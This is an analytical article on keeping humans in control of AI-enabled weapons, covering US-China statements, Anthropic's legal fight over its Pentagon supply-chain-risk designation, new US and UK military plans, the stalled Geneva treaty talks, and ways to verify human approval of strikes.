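Two years later, the two governments appeared to go further. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, although China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. Bessent's wording covers far more weapons than the Lima statement but sets a weaker requirement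 for each. An officer who launches a missile that finds its own target is "involved" in the decision, so both countries could field such missiles without breaking the agreement.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the United States, a dispute over a company's terms of use brought the argument about loosening the requirement to court. Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. After months of negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic estimates the lost business at billions of dollars, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

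Anthropic said that AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons. Better test results could overcome that objection, but not that of the many campaigners who hold that a machine should never choose whom to kill. The company's refusal also did not cover decision support. When the Iran war began, Claude was in use inside Maven, helping to propose targets that officers then approved. Anthropic had in effect set its limit at the approval step, and Dorsey and other critics say such limits miss much of the danger.

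The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting any limits on military operations. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). One company's refusal therefore could not keep the military from using advanced AI, just as a state that shows restraint cannot make its rival do the same.

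Two courts then ruled in opposite ways on the two designations. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism and had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted Hegseth's argument that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

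Any weapon that depends on outside software faces that danger, and the June 2026 memorandum addresses it by barring suppliers from disabling military AI. But the government's lawyers also told Judge Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. If they are right, the department has reason to be cautious about the supplier, but it would also have trouble showing that such a model is safe to use in a weapon without human approval.

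Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026), Anthropic's petition says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company also warned the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. These rulings concern how far a supplier can insist that a person approve an attack when the government does not, but none decides whether that approval is required.

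### American and British plans

The Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command shows how much the United States values numbers and quick adaptation. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth, when announcing it, said Ukraine's lesson was "not that one type of drone wins wars" but that a force needs a system built to adapt. The Pentagon plans to put buying and fighting under one four-star headquarters so that operators and engineers can change their weapons together. A November 30 memo gives the command the mission of "winning the cost exchange", or destroying targets worth more than the weapons it uses.

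The Pentagon intends to send Trump a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027. A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, but Vincent reports that the memo also provides for the defense secretary to delegate existing authorities if Congress does not pass legislation. Congress may therefore have less leverage over how the drones operate than the legal requirement suggests.

As Vincent describes them, neither the announcement nor the memo changes the rules on human approval, but the plans could make the requirement harder to keep. If the command buys tens of thousands of drones and creates career paths mainly for people who build and operate them, there will be too few reviewers, and the backlog will become an argument for letting the weapons decide. The services could prevent this by training reviewers along with operators.

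Britain is also trying to speed up targeting. Its 2025 Strategic Defence Review promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, at a cost of more than £1 billion, to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces. Such a network can send a drone's picture to whichever gun or missile is best placed, while a person still approves the strike. This shortens the time spent on processing and communication, so human approval takes up a larger share of the total time.

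On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said that Britain would pursue an international compact during its G20 presidency in 2027. He was speaking about AI in general, and Britain had been more cautious about weapons. In October it did not back an Irish-led statement in which 50 states, including France and Germany, demanded a strict mandate to negotiate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Guardian. The two positions are compatible if "control" includes the limits and supervision that British policy already accepts in place of approval.

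### The review conference in Geneva

The Irish-led statement was aimed at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva that November, where states could decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. The convention restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiaries. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The Irish-led group wanted experts to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and report a draft protocol that year.

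The conference ended on November 21, 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Members gave an expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They put off deciding whether it would be binding (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text grew weaker over a week of talks. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday the draft called for a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. That night it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. the text still said "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, and Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 "elaborate"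 had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news reports describe the same outcome.

Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Both arguments have some force, because an attack on civilians is illegal whatever weapon carries it out. But existing law does not specify how much of the decision a person must make, which the majority wanted to settle. The two governments also have an interest in the answer. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes both as wanting more freedom to develop such weapons.

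The size of the majority depends on who counts as a supporter. The Stop Killer Robots campaign counts 98 states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the 98 as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a treaty.

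The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a significant step forward, since consensus ruled out anything stronger. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), drawing on The Guardian, reports that the convention has produced no new weapons law for 30 years. That record makes a binding protocol by 2028 look unlikely while Russia and the United States oppose one.

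Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to seek them outside the convention. Governments did this when they agreed the bans on antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, without the United States, Russia or China. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a standard for its members and put pressure on arms makers. But it would do little to reassure a state whose main rival had refused to sign, and that state is the one most tempted to drop human approval.

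### What an outsider can verify

Even a treaty that every major power signed would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a software update can switch a drone from waiting for human approval to choosing its own targets without changing how it looks from outside.

Wreckage can sometimes show that no approval took place in flight, as with the Russian drones that had no modems or antennas. But the presence of an antenna proves little, because the crew may not have used it. The timing of attacks is also weak evidence. If 50 drones hit 50 targets within ten seconds, 50 officers may each have approved one strike, one officer may have approved the whole list an hour earlier, or nobody may have approved anything.

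Detection can make restraint worthwhile even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two states in the model make their choice every year. If both keep approval, each gets 3 a year, or 30 over ten years. A state that secretly drops approval gets 4 a year until its rival finds out and drops it too, and 2 a year after that. If the rival finds out after two years, the cheater ends up with 24, less than it would have got by keeping approval. If the rival takes eight years, the cheater gets 36. The cheater comes out ahead only if the cheating stays hidden for more than five years.

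Records could shorten that time. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that each weapon system store what its operator saw and ordered, and that states protect the records with cryptography. A state could deposit a digital fingerprint of each record soon after an attack, without revealing the contents. If another government later questioned the attack, inspectors could open the record and compare it with the fingerprint to detect any later change. The method cannot detect a record that was false from the start, or a second stock of drones that keep no records. Armies would also hesitate to show inspectors how they find targets.

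Neither an authentic record of an officer's click nor the approval rate would show whether the officer had judged the target. An army can test this by secretly mixing known errors into the nominated targets, with safeguards to prevent any real attack on them. Given 20 such errors, a reviewer who catches 60% will reject about 12, while one who barely looks may reject two. A government could run this test on its own officers every month, but it would be very unlikely to let a rival run it, because the rival would learn which decoys get past them.
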